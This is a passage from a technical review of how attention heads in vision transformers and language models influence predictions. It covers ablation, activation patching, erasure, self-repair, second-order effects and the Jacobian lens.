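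The published results do not distinguish between an amplified bias and a different signal. One reason is that L0H9 writes to every token. The attribution score covers only what the head adds at the masked patches, whereas scaling also changes what it adds at the visible ones. The additions at visible patches do not directly affect the codes predicted for the notch, but later heads can carry them to the notch. Scaling also shrinks the part of the head's output that is the same for every image, which can disturb later layers in ways unrelated to convexity.

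The scaling method comes from a language-model study that had similar difficulties, even with heads much deeper in the network. Yu and colleagues gave models prompts that contained a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and asked for the capital. In Pythia-1.4b, which has 24 layers, they found a head in layer 15 that directly promoted the memorized answer, Warsaw. They chose the head and its scaling factor on 200 prompts, then applied them to all 62,992. Multiplying the head's value vectors by −0.7 raised the share of answers that repeated the false capital from 26% to 86.2% and reduced the share of memorized answers from 43% to 4%.

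The intervention also changed how the model answered, so the result may not come only from removing the head's direct contribution to "Warsaw". The number of answers beginning "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440. Yu and colleagues suggest that turning the head down made the model attend more to the prompt and copy from it, which would be an indirect effect, but they say this needs more testing.

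They also found a head in layer 11 that gave similar results when scaled. Its weights, projected onto the vocabulary, were much harder to interpret than those of the layer 15 head, which clearly promoted geographical words. So scaling a head can have a strong effect even when the head has no obvious direct role that explains it. The same may be true of L0H9, which can act through 11 later layers.

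### An experiment on the direct path alone

A modest extension of the BEiT experiment could separate the two effects. A researcher would run the intact model on each dart and record the final residual stream $z_p$ at every masked patch, along with the vector $a_p$ that L0H9 added there, after any LayerScale. The direct-only version of the intervention is then

$$z_p^{\text{direct}} = z_p - 0.7\,a_p$$

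followed by the usual final normalization and output matrix. Every later head and MLP keeps its original output. The researcher would compute the same Jensen-Shannon similarities from the result and compare them with those from the full intervention at $\alpha = 0.3$.

The reverse experiment would isolate the indirect effect. Here the researcher runs the model with L0H9 scaled to 0.3, then restores the missing part of its vector at the very end:

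$$z_p^{\text{indirect}} = z_p^{\text{scaled}} + 0.7\,a_p$$

This works well for a first-layer head because nothing before it has changed, so its unscaled output is the same in both runs. If the direct-only version leaves the completions convex and the indirect-only version makes them concave, L0H9 acts through later layers. Similarities are not additive, so the researcher should also report the change in the logit difference, which splits exactly into direct and indirect parts if the scale of the final normalization stays fixed.

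Direct logit attribution could then help to trace the indirect part. With the final scale fixed, the whole change in the logit difference at a masked patch is

$$\Delta_p = -0.7\,s_p + \sum_c \left(s'_{c,p} - s_{c,p}\right)$$

where $s_p$ is L0H9's normal score, and $s_{c,p}$ and $s'_{c,p}$ are the scores of a later head or MLP $c$ before and after the scaling. The sum would show which late components respond. Perhaps convex heads in the last layer become weaker, or perhaps L9H6 pushes harder for the notch. Either would be more informative than the score of L0H9 alone.

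To test whether later layers amplify L0H9's weak bias or use a different signal from the head, the researcher could split its vector into two parts, one along the figure-minus-ground direction, adjusted for the final gain, and one perpendicular to it. With the scale fixed, only the first part contributes to the attribution score. Removing each part in turn and letting later layers respond would show which part they rely on. If removing the perpendicular part produced most of the shift, the head's importance would not come from the weak preference that drew attention to it. The same tests on the other 11 heads in layer 0 would provide the missing controls.

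### One model and one kind of shape

Arnold and Gröbner acknowledge two main limits. They analysed a single architecture, and they used synthetic shapes designed to be ambiguous. They plan to extend the work to more natural images, and say the findings need to be replicated in models of other sizes and in models trained in other ways.

The preference for convex shapes may depend a good deal on training. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning a self-supervised model to classify images substantially reduced its sensitivity to the overall arrangement of an image, so a BEiT classifier may not share the preference of the BEiT that predicts codes. Its readout would also differ. Probes detected convexity cues in many models, but these models don't necessarily each have a counterpart to L0H9, since the preference could arise from different heads or from many heads together.

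Arnold and Gröbner also suggest that control over such heads could make models more reliable in medical imaging, where a small dent in an outline may be important for diagnosis. But when Yu and colleagues tested their scaled heads in a language model on a broader set of factual questions, the model gave fewer memorized answers, fewer false answers and more invalid output. A first-layer head in BEiT processes every image, so turning it down to preserve notches could also damage predictions unrelated to notches.

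## Changing early heads and tokens and letting the change spread

Scaling L0H9 changed the input to every later layer of BEiT, so the experiment measured the head's total effect. Researchers have similarly altered whole tokens, single heads, groups of heads and the connections between components in other vision transformers. Most of these experiments capture influence that direct attribution leaves out, but few isolate the earliest heads.

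### Moving tokens between images

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count black shapes on an empty background. Each shape was a square covering one patch or a rectangle covering three, so every patch was completely filled or empty. The 12-layer model output a count from 1 to 10 and reached 100% accuracy on its test images.

They then used activation patching, replacing a token's state at one layer with the state from a run on another image and recomputing all later layers. In their main example, one image contained a square and a rectangle, and the other contained only the square. They measured how each replacement changed the logit for "2" relative to the logit for "1".

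| Token moved between the two runs | Layers in which the move changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The rectangle, or the empty patches in its place | Early |
| The square, which was in both images | Middle |
| The class token | Final |

Each move worked in both directions. Putting the rectangle's early state into the one-shape run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and putting the empty patches into the two-shape run changed it from 2 to 1.

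The result for the square is the most informative about attention. The square had the same pixels and position in both images, so its token entered layer 0 in the same state. Any later difference between the two versions of the token must have come from heads that brought in information from other patches, or from MLPs that processed this information. Moving the token changed the count, so later layers used some of what those heads had written. The effect was entirely indirect, because the model doesn't compute its output from the square's token.

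The heads responsible may not have been early ones. In further examples with three or four shapes, moving tokens affected the count at layers 6 to 9, after at least six layers had written to them. The tokens also held an incomplete record of the count. When an image contained only a rectangle, replacing its token with the version from a three-shape image raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 7 and 8, but never to 3.

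The early result for the rectangle roughly shows when its information left its own patches. Once its patches no longer changed the answer, later heads could not have been relying on those patches alone to detect it. Heads in the preceding layers had presumably passed the evidence to other tokens, which would be an indirect effect of fairly early heads. Alternatively, the later layers may still have read the rectangle's patches but given more weight to other tokens that carried conflicting evidence.

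Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the count from each kind of token, and found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to the token's influence on the answer. All the probes did poorly in the early layers. By the middle layers, a probe on the class token was over 90% accurate, but moving that token did not yet change the answer. Probes on object tokens reached the same accuracy only in the final layers, when moving those tokens no longer had any effect.

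The class token matters most for direct attribution. Moving it at an early layer also moves everything the previous layers added to it, including the direct contributions of all their heads. The model still gave the count that matched the patch tokens, so these contributions did not determine the answer.

Huang and Chang found the same patterns across 20 pairs of images, but in only one model and with shapes that fitted the patch grid exactly. A single token was enough to detect a square. In a photograph, an ear may cross several patches and resemble other things, so early heads may need to do more processing before a token represents anything useful.

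### Shuffling class tokens

A lab note from January 2026, *Early information in ViT CLS tokens is not used*, describes a similar test on ImageNet photographs. The researcher ran the photographs in random batches of 128 and shuffled the class (CLS) tokens within each batch at one chosen layer. Each photograph then continued through the network with its own patch tokens and another photograph's class token, except for an average of one photograph per batch that kept its own class token by chance.

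The test covered five models with different readouts. A supervised ViT-B/16 and a fine-tuned BEiT used only the class token, though BEiT's readout depends on its settings. DeiT averaged the outputs of the class token and a distillation token, an extra token trained to match the predictions of another network. DINOv2 combined the class token with the average of the patch tokens. The CLIP variant used only the average of the patch tokens.

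In every model, probes decoded steadily more class information from the class token at deeper layers. But shuffling the tokens affected accuracy only in the last layers, and in the CLIP variant it never had much effect. For DeiT and DINOv2, the researcher repeated the test using only the class token as the readout. DeiT again lost accuracy only in the later layers, while DINOv2 lost a roughly constant amount from the change of readout itself. In each of the four models other than CLIP, accuracy fell to chance at the last layer in at least one version of the test, which confirms that the shuffle worked.

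This bears on direct effects because the class token is a running sum. Suppose the shuffle takes place just before layer $k$ and gives photograph $i$ the class token of photograph $j$. The final class token is then

$$z_i^{\text{shuffled}} = z^{\text{start}} + \sum_{\ell<k} u_j^{\ell} + \sum_{\ell\ge k} \tilde{u}_i^{\ell}$$

where $u_j^{\ell}$ is everything that the heads and MLP of layer $\ell$ added to the class token of photograph $j$, and $\tilde{u}_i^{\ell}$ is what a later layer adds after the shuffle. Every direct contribution from the early layers now belongs to the wrong photograph. In the earlier example, a head added 0.15 points towards "cat" on the cat photograph and 0.10 on a picture of a dog. If those two pictures exchanged class tokens, the cat photograph would receive the 0.10, assuming the same final scale.

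Gandelsman and colleagues replaced only direct terms in the final sum with averages. The shuffle is a harsher test in that it inserts evidence from a particular wrong image and also changes the information later heads can get from the class token. But it lets later layers respond, so they may correct some of the wrong evidence. Both experiments preserve the constant part of the early contributions, since the shuffled tokens have the same average as the originals.

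The models still classified the photographs correctly, so they did not need the image-specific part of the early direct contributions. The information identifying the correct class must have come from the patch tokens. The shuffle left these tokens unchanged, so they still contained everything early heads had written to them. The experiment doesn't measure how much of that information came from early heads, because patch tokens also carry information from their own pixels.

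A wrong class token might have damaged the patch tokens in later layers, since patch tokens can attend to it. The damage was probably small, because Vilas and colleagues found that patch tokens in ViT-B/32 can build up class information without the class token.

The lab note also decoded the class token of ViT-B/16 with the model's own classifier. At layer 5, the correct class ranked first for only about 10% of photographs, but its identifiability, the score based on its rank, was about 95%. Probes trained separately for each layer were much more accurate, which suggests that the class token represents classes differently at different depths. The middle layers therefore held a lot of class information that the final prediction did not depend on.

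The title's phrase "not used" may be too strong. The patch tokens could contain the same information as the class token, so the model might normally use the class token but rely on the patch tokens after a shuffle.

The CLIP result is weak evidence about direct contributions in ordinary CLIP. In the CLIP models that Radford and colleagues trained, the image vector comes from the class token, but the tested variant averaged the patch tokens and fed the average to a newly trained classifier. Nothing written to the variant's class token, at any depth, therefore has a direct effect. The variant's accuracy was also poor, and a probe on its final class token did better than the averaged readout.

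Some evidence suggests that ordinary CLIP also moves much of its class information to the class token late. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that, in probes of CLIP ViT-L/14, the class token held less class information than typical patch tokens in the middle layers and overtook them only in the final layers. Some unusual patch tokens also drew attention away from useful ones. Replacing them with nearby normal tokens in the final layers raised the share of captions for which the correct COCO image ranked first from 35.3% to 37.5%. Late changes to patch tokens can therefore affect CLIP's output, though this result doesn't identify the heads that wrote to them.

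Training experiments also suggest that early additions to the class token are unnecessary. Before settling on CaiT's design, Touvron and colleagues improved accuracy by inserting the class token partway through an otherwise ordinary vision transformer. Their explanation is that in a standard model the same weights have to guide attention between patches and prepare the class token for the classifier. In CaiT, the first layer that gathered patch information into the class token provided most of the benefit.

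### Suppressing CLIP heads one at a time

The token experiments combine the effects of many heads. Lin and colleagues tested individual heads, including early ones, by reducing each head's attention to the image patches in a Chinese-language CLIP. The change spread through all later layers, so the results are total effects of this particular alteration.

Their measure was mean recall on 1,000 image–text pairs. For each caption, the model ranked the images, and mean recall averages the percentages of captions whose correct image came first, in the top five and in the top ten. The intact model scored 79.9%. Counting the heads in the full results shows how the effects were spread:

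| Layers | Heads that changed recall by more than 0.3 points | Lowest recall | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 3 of 48 | 77.2% (L3H11) | 80.2% (L0H4 and L3H8) |
| 4–7 | 8 of 48 | 78.6% (L5H3) | 80.4% (L6H11) |
| 8–11 | 21 of 48 | 76.2% (L11H1) | 81.1% (L11H6) |

Most of the influential heads were in the last third of the network, including ten in layer 11. Almost all the early heads had little effect, but suppressing L3H11 lowered recall by 2.7 points, more than suppressing any other head except L11H1 and L8H2. Suppressing L2H7 lowered recall by 1.1 points, and suppressing L3H2 lowered it by 0.7. No head in layers 0 or 1 changed recall by more than 0.3 points.

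At least one early head, L3H11, mattered about as much as the most important late heads. Its effect could have been largely indirect, through the eight layers that followed it, but Lin and colleagues did not calculate the direct attribution scores that would separate direct from indirect effects.

The small effects of the other early heads are weaker evidence than they appear, because the alteration itself may have been small. Suppose a head gives the class token a share $c$ of its attention and the patches the rest. After Lin and colleagues divide the patch weights by ten and rescale, the patches still have the share

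$$\frac{0.1\,(1-c)}{0.1\,(1-c)+c}$$

After the procedure, a head that had split its attention equally between the class token and the patches would keep only 9% on the patches. But a head that had spread its attention evenly over the class token and 196 patches would keep 95% on them, so its output would hardly change. An early head that compares neighbouring patches may give the class token even less weight, so a recall of 79.9% might mean only that the procedure left the head almost intact. Mean ablation would avoid this problem.

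Lin and colleagues also searched for sets of heads to suppress together. For English-language CLIP models, the chosen sets contained more heads from the early and late layers than from the middle. In ViT-B, suppressing about 31% of all heads raised mean recall on the COCO test set from 58.9% to 61.5%. This suggests that many early heads are unnecessary or even harmful for retrieval, though suppression may have changed some of them very little. In the Chinese models, the chosen heads were spread more evenly over the layers.

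### Heads with a joint effect

Removing one head at a time can also underestimate the importance of early layers if several heads do similar work. If two heads detect the edge of an ear, either may be enough for the later layers. *Beyond Head Importance* (Yang, Liu and Nie, 2026) studied this problem in video transformers, which extend the patch grid over time. The models had 24 layers with 16 heads each.

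In each of 3,000 trials, they mean-ablated a random quarter of the heads, trained a new linear classifier on the altered model's output and measured the drop in accuracy. A head's importance was the average drop over the trials in which it was ablated. In V-JEPA, a model trained to predict the features of hidden parts of a video, ablating the most important quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on an action recognition task by 34.3 points, while ablating the quarter with the shortest spatial attention range reduced it by 43.6 points.

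The short-range heads mattered more as a group than their individual rankings suggested. To find out why, Yang and colleagues slightly changed the central token of a video and measured the response at distant tokens, keeping either the long-range or the short-range half of the heads. The long-range half produced the stronger response in the early layers. The short-range half produced the stronger response deeper in the network, because each head could pass information a short distance and later heads could pass it further. A contribution that travels this way is indirect at every step except possibly the last.

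Many of these heads did not need to adapt their attention to the video. The researchers replaced each ablated head's attention weights with a fixed pattern that depended only on the relative positions of tokens, while the content still came from the current video. This recovered 56% of the accuracy lost from ablating the short-range group, compared with 27% for the most important group. The fixed patterns resemble the geometric patterns Joseph found in the first layer of an image model. Such patterns can strongly affect what later layers receive, even when they look trivial.

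Yang and colleagues also measured how much ablating a head changed the residual stream, first right after attention and then after the MLP in the same layer. The change right after attention was almost unrelated to the head's importance, with a rank correlation of −0.05. After the MLP, the correlation was −0.21, which is negative because the most important head has rank 1. Both correlations are weak, but they suggest that a head's importance depends on how the MLP processes its output.

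These groups came from the whole network, so the figures do not isolate the effect of early layers. Training a new classifier after each ablation also measures how much useful information remained, which may differ from the effect on a fixed classifier.

### Pruning individual connections

Ablating a head changes all its routes to the output at once. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) introduced Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), which tests each connection separately. It treats a vision transformer as a network of edges, each carrying one component's output to a later component or directly to the logits. The edge from a head to the logits carries exactly the head's direct contribution.

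To find the edges that matter for a class such as "zebra", the method works as follows:

1. Take 128 photographs that the model classifies correctly, and pair each with a copy in which an image-editing model has replaced the zebra with plausible background.
2. Run the model on both versions and record what each component sends along each edge.
3. Replace the signal on one edge with the signal from the zebra-free copy, and let the components after it respond.
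4. If the target logit difference hardly changes, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise restore the original signal.
5. Continue through the other edges. Those that still carry their original signal form the circuit for the class.

To keep the number of edges manageable, the researchers gave all the heads in a layer one shared input but kept their outputs separate. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads then has about 2,040 edges. A head in layer 0 has 24 outgoing edges: 11 to later attention steps, 12 to MLPs and one to the logits. A head in layer 11 has only two, one to the MLP in its own layer and one to the logits. An early head therefore has many more ways to affect the logits indirectly, but the number of edges doesn't measure how strongly the model uses each one.

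On a supervised ViT-B, circuits with about 200 edges, fewer than 10% of the total, were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the target class. The best competing method, which estimates the importance of edges from gradients, needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy.

The model has 144 edges from heads to the logits, including 48 from layers 0 to 3. Żukowska and colleagues do not report how many of those 48 survived pruning. They break down their results by class and type of edge, but not by the depth of the sending head. The count would be a useful test of early direct effects, because a surviving edge would mean that the head's response to the zebra itself, rather than to the background, affected the logits enough to pass the threshold.

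The researchers extracted 20 circuits per class, each from a different sample of 128 images. Most edges from heads to attention steps and MLPs appeared in fewer than half of the runs, so a count from a single run would not be enough. Different sets of connections can apparently support the same prediction, and an edge may be missing from one circuit because other connections serve the same function.

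Another experiment by Żukowska and colleagues provides some evidence about early layers. Writing a word such as "orange" on a photograph can make CLIP classify it as an orange. The researchers extracted circuits for this effect in a CLIP ViT-B/32 and weakened the signals that the added text produced in them. With large text, the attack success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. The attacks also became much less successful when the researchers weakened signals only on edges ending in early layers, while doing the same to an equal number of random edges had a much weaker effect.

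Edges that end in early layers connect to other components rather than to the logits, so this result suggests an indirect influence. The method doesn't fully separate indirect from direct influence, because it changes the sending component's output, which may also alter its direct contribution to the logits.

### Errors that can distort head ablation

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, warns that an ablation experiment can easily give the wrong answer. Huang tested this only on two language models, GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2, but the problems probably also apply to vision transformers because they combine their heads in the same way.

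Programmers usually ablate a head with a hook, a small function that alters a value while the network runs, and the hook has to act at the right point. In ViT-Base, a hook removes head 0 if it sets the first 64 numbers to zero before the layer's output matrix mixes the heads together. If it does this afterwards, it removes a small part of every head's output and leaves most of head 0's contribution in place.

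Huang found this error in existing code and compared the correct and incorrect versions on GPT-2 small, using a task that required the model to repeat a sequence of words. Across the 144 heads, the correlation between the correct and incorrect effects was 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. On DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001, and the lists again did not overlap.

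Accuracy can also hide an effect when it is close to its minimum or maximum. GPT-2 small answered 0.0% of simple additions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, where an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its answers. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can still change in both cases. Huang and Chang's counting model was 100% accurate, so accuracy could have hidden effects there too, but they measured logit differences. The class-token shuffle relied on accuracy alone, so it could have missed smaller effects in the early layers.

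The effect of ablating a head should also be compared with the effect of ablating random heads. Huang chose the five most influential heads on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. Four of the five were in the first two layers (L0H0, L0H7, L0H10 and L1H3), so early heads had some of the largest total effects in GPT-2 small.

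Those heads may still have had no special role in copying. When Huang compared the damage to copying with the damage to addition, the evidence for an effect specific to copying was weak in GPT-2 small (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger repeat (p = 0.274), though it was clear in DistilGPT2. Ablating a first-layer head can disrupt many later computations, and Huang set the heads' outputs to zero, which may add to the disruption by creating states that never occurred in training.

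Some vision studies include random controls. *Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports one for a ViT-B/16 tested on the Waterbirds images. Removing heads that the researchers identified as interfering raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 47.0% to 60.1%. Removing random heads raised it only to 49.9% on average over five trials.

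The results of Lin and colleagues include a partial control for L3H11 in the Chinese CLIP. Suppressing L3H11 lowered recall to 77.2%, while suppressing any one of the other 11 heads in layer 3 left it between 79.2% and 80.2%, so the drop was not typical of that layer. But L3H11 stands out partly because it had the largest early effect on those 1,000 pairs, so its importance should be confirmed on new images with an ablation that is equally strong for every head.

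## When later layers erase or compensate for a head's output

A head's direct score can be arithmetically correct and still misrepresent the head's effect on a prediction. One cause is erasure. In a simple example, an early head adds 1 point towards "cat", later components use its vector, and a later head then adds the vector's negative. Attribution gives the first head +1 and the second −1, but together they add nothing to the logit difference. The other cause is compensation, or self-repair. When a researcher removes a head, later components change their output and restore part of the loss, so removing a head with a direct score of 1 may lower the logit difference by only 0.3 points.

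The best evidence for both comes from language models, and much of it dates from 2023 and early 2024.

### A first-layer head whose output disappears

Elhage and colleagues had suggested that components might clear information from the residual stream to make room for more. Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case of this in gelu-4l, a language model with four layers. They tracked a head's vector $b$ through the network with a projection ratio:

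$$\text{PR}(x, b) = \frac{x \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

If $x$ is the residual stream at some later point, a ratio of 1 means the whole vector is still there, and 0 means nothing remains along its direction. If $x$ is a later component's output, a negative ratio means the component writes in the opposite direction.

For L0H2, the median ratio over 300 texts of 1,024 tokens rose to about 1 when the head wrote its vector, stayed there through layer 1, and fell to about 0 after the attention step of layer 2. Six heads in layer 2, L2H2 to L2H7, had consistently negative ratios with a median sum of −0.903, so together they typically removed about nine tenths of the vector.

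These heads might have written in the opposite direction for unrelated reasons. To check, Dao and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input that the layer 2 heads use to compute their value vectors, and left the attention weights unchanged. The heads then stopped removing the vector, so the removal was a response to L0H2.

The researchers then chose four prompts on which attribution would mislead:

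| Prompt | Top prediction | Runner-up | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
| The start of a method in a Python class | two underscores | get | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

L0H2 had a sizeable direct score on all of these prompts, although the right answer depends on the words in the prompt. Its scores did not change when the researchers replaced its input with unrelated text of the same length, but the same replacement strongly affected the highest-scoring heads. L0H2 appears to encode position, so its apparent preference for "bottom" over "top" reflected only where the word fell in the text.

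On about 30,000 positions in ordinary text, the total direct score of the six clean-up heads had only a weak negative correlation with L0H2's score (−0.159), perhaps because those heads also have other functions. The correlation was −0.716 for the part of their output computed from L0H2's vector.

This result comes from one small model, on prompts picked to make attribution fail. Subtracting L0H2's average output at each position would also have removed most of its score on those prompts, since the score hardly depended on the text. In a vision transformer, the class token has the same position in every image, so an early head that adds only positional information there adds a constant, which mean ablation leaves unchanged. Erasure would be harder to spot if the head's output varied with the image.

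### What later layers do when a head is missing

Dao and colleagues planned to look for clean-up in other models. In related work on self-repair, researchers remove a component and measure how later components respond.

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 Small, on sentences that the model has to complete with the right person's name. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports the effect of ablating three "name mover" heads in layer 9, which copy the name into the prediction. Two later heads, L10H7 and L11H10, normally suppress the copied name. They suppressed it less after the ablation, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Other backup heads worked by a different mechanism.

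McGrath and colleagues found that when they replaced a layer, later layers compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. A layer's direct effect therefore poorly predicted how the logits changed when it was missing. They also found that late MLPs partly cancelled what earlier components had written.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

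$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct word's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is lost and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In a test of Pythia-1B on a million tokens, later layers partly compensated for the loss of many heads. The compensation varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original loss. For some heads with large direct effects, such as L20H14 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit.

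Erasure is one source of self-repair. Suppose an early head adds 1 point to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a few neurons were often responsible for much of it. In Llama-7B, whose MLPs have 11,008 neurons per layer, the most active repairing neuron often made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of head L30H8. But the neurons responsible changed with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairing neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

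Opposite scores alone do not prove erasure, because an earlier component may have caused both. In the worked example with four coordinates, the early head adds 0.15 points towards "cat" and the MLP subtracts 0.15. These direct scores would be the same whether the MLP was responding to the head or to the initial token. If it was responding to the head, removing the head would also remove the MLP's subtraction, so the pair's total contribution would stay at zero. If it was responding to the initial token, the MLP would still subtract 0.15, and the total would fall by that amount.

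### Repair by the final normalization

Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no later heads or MLPs to compensate for them. The cause was the final normalization. Removing a vector usually shortens the residual stream, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ is the scale before the removal and $S'$ the scale after it, then

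$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

For the early head in the worked example, the first term is about +0.28 and the second about −0.17. They sum to the 0.11-point rise found earlier with the strict measure of Baroni and colleagues. Rushing and Nanda count this effect of the scale as self-repair, although no head or MLP has responded.

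How often removing a head's output shrinks the normalization scale depends on what replaces that output. For L11H2 in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects, the scale shrank in 90.66% of cases when the replacement was output from unrelated text, 98.75% when it was an average, and 100% when it was zero. Across many layers, normalization made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. This figure is a rough guide, partly because extreme values had to be capped.

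Most vision transformers end in the same normalization, so they should show some of this effect too. It would be easy to miss in accuracy figures, because changing the scale multiplies all logit differences by the same factor, apart from fixed bias terms, and so rarely changes which class has the highest logit.

### Self-repair and early heads

If the final scale stays fixed, Rushing and Nanda's measure is the indirect effect. Removing the edge head in the invented example at the start lowers the margin by 3 points, of which 0.1 is direct. The formula gives −3 − (−0.1) = −2.9, which Rushing and Nanda would call downstream breakage. Removing an early head may often cause both breakage and repair. The same −2.9 could arise if heads that rely on edges lost 5 points and other heads recovered 2.1. A total effect can therefore understate how much of the normal computation passes through an early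 head.

They concentrated on heads with large direct effects, mostly in later layers, so their results provide little evidence of how often this happens. They remark that heads with basic functions, such as attending to the previous word, did not seem to be repaired. Early heads in an image model might also be hard to replace, but the remark is informal and concerns a different kind of model.

For vision transformers, Takatsuki and colleagues suggested that the Hydra effect could explain some of their ablation results, but they did not test this. The closest thing to a measurement comes from *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024), which studies MLP neurons in a 12-layer CLIP ViT-B/32. When they mean-ablated all the neurons in layer 9 and let later layers respond, ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%. When they removed only the neurons' influence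 through the value vectors of later heads, with everything else held fixed, accuracy was 29.6%.

The first intervention removed more of the neurons' influence but did less damage, so other effects of the ablation must have offset part of the loss. The researchers attribute this to self-repair. The final normalization is an unlikely explanation, since it hardly affects which class scores highest, but the comparison doesn't identify the components that responded. It also tested neurons in a late layer rather than attention heads.

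Other results are consistent with erasure or compensation but do not demonstrate either. Vilas and colleagues found that most MLPs in image classifiers lowered the correct class's logit more often than chance, as they would if they erased earlier evidence. In the class-token shuffle, later layers may have corrected the wrong evidence, or there may have been too little of it to matter.

There seems to be no published head-by-head measurement of self-repair in a vision transformer. A straightforward way to make one would be to replace one head's output, hold the final scale fixed, and compare the direct scores of every later component before and after. Listing the gains and losses separately would show how much breakage and how much repair the total combines. The projection ratio at the class token would test for erasure in the intact model.

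### Following an output through one later head

Direct attribution can also be extended to include some later processing. For a neuron in CLIP, the 2024 study defines a second-order effect as everything that reaches the image vector through exactly one later attention head. The neuron adds a vector to each token, a later head moves part of it to the class token, and the model projects the result onto its output.

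The same calculation would work for an early attention head. If the head adds $u_i$ at token $i$, its second-order score, leaving out normalization, would be

$$s^{(2)} = \sum_{\text{later heads}} \sum_i \alpha_i\, d \cdot W_O W_V u_i$$

where $\alpha_i$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ belong to the later head and $d$ is the direction for "cat" minus "dog". Unlike direct attribution, this gives credit for vectors on patch tokens in a class-token model. It would also detect the kind of clean-up that Dao and colleagues found, because their stronger correlation came from the same calculation restricted to six later heads.

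The method only approximates a head's influence. It holds the attention weights fixed, which ignores the head's effect on where later heads attend, and it leaves out later MLPs and any path through two or more later heads. These omissions matter most for early layers. In a 12-layer model with 12 heads per layer, a head in layer 0 has 132 paths through one later head and 7,920 through two later heads in different layers, before counting MLPs.

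In ViT-B/32, ablating second-order effects did the most damage in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Gandelsman and colleagues found that only late MLPs had substantial second-order effects. Early neurons could still have large total effects through longer paths. In a ViT-L, the damage was smaller and spread over more layers.

Each neuron's second-order effect was large for fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction in CLIP's shared space approximated it well. The researchers tested these directions by using them to find concepts that a neuron confuses, then generating pictures that combined those concepts. An average of 22.7 of 100 pictures made CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, compared with 6.3 when the concepts came from ordinary ablation. This is good evidence that second-order effects capture something the model uses. But all the neurons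 tested were in layers 8 to 10, and the researchers didn't calculate the scores of early attention heads.

### Averaging the effect of all later layers

A Jacobian lens includes longer paths by treating all the later layers as one linear map. The Jacobian is a table that records how much each coordinate of the final state changes in response to a tiny change in each coordinate of an earlier state. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the lens for language models in July 2026, and *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes how it works and compares it with the logit lens.

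The lens averages the Jacobian over many inputs to get one matrix $\bar J_\ell$ for each layer. Multiplying a class or word direction by the transpose of this matrix gives the direction at layer $\ell$ that, on average, most increases the output score for that class or word. The logit lens uses the output direction itself.

The connection to direct attribution follows from the residual stream. Since the stream carries a vector $a$ forward while later components add their responses to it, the Jacobian from a token to itself is the identity matrix plus a matrix $K$ for those responses. Leaving out the final normalization,

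$$d \cdot \bar J_\ell\, a = d \cdot a + d \cdot K a$$

The first term is the direct score, and the second estimates the indirect effect at the same token. If later heads reliably erase $a$, then $Ka$ is close to $-a$ and the total is close to zero. For a vector on a patch token in a class-token model, there is no direct term, so only the response of later layers contributes to the total.

MicroLens found large differences between Jacobian-lens and logit-lens directions in Gemma-3-4B-it, a language model with 34 layers. Zahedi and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing a given city, such as Dallas. At the city's name, the Jacobian lens had the state among its top five words from a median of layer 7, and the logit lens only from layer 22. They then replaced one state with another at layer 21, such as "Texas" with "California". The model gave the new state's capital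 for 92% of pairs when they used the Jacobian directions, and for 38% when they used the logit-lens directions. For the same word, the two directions were almost perpendicular at layer 8, so an early head could write something that later layers turn into "Texas" and still have a direct score near zero.

The model did not always use a word at the position where it was readable. The state was also readable at the last token, but replacing it there produced the new state's capital for at most 8% of pairs.

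The lens makes two main approximations. It describes the response to small changes, so it can miss a backup head that activates only when another head is completely absent. It also averages over contexts. In tests on antonyms and translation, the Jacobian directions changed the answer for at most 1% of pairs, while copying the new word's whole state succeeded for at least 80%. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that averaging loses the meaning of words with many senses. An early edge detector might have the same problem, because an edge can be evidence for a cat in one photograph and a teapot in another.

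The lens may also be least informative in the early layers, where it would be most useful. *U-Space* (2026) reports that in language models, the lens is most informative after the first third of the network.

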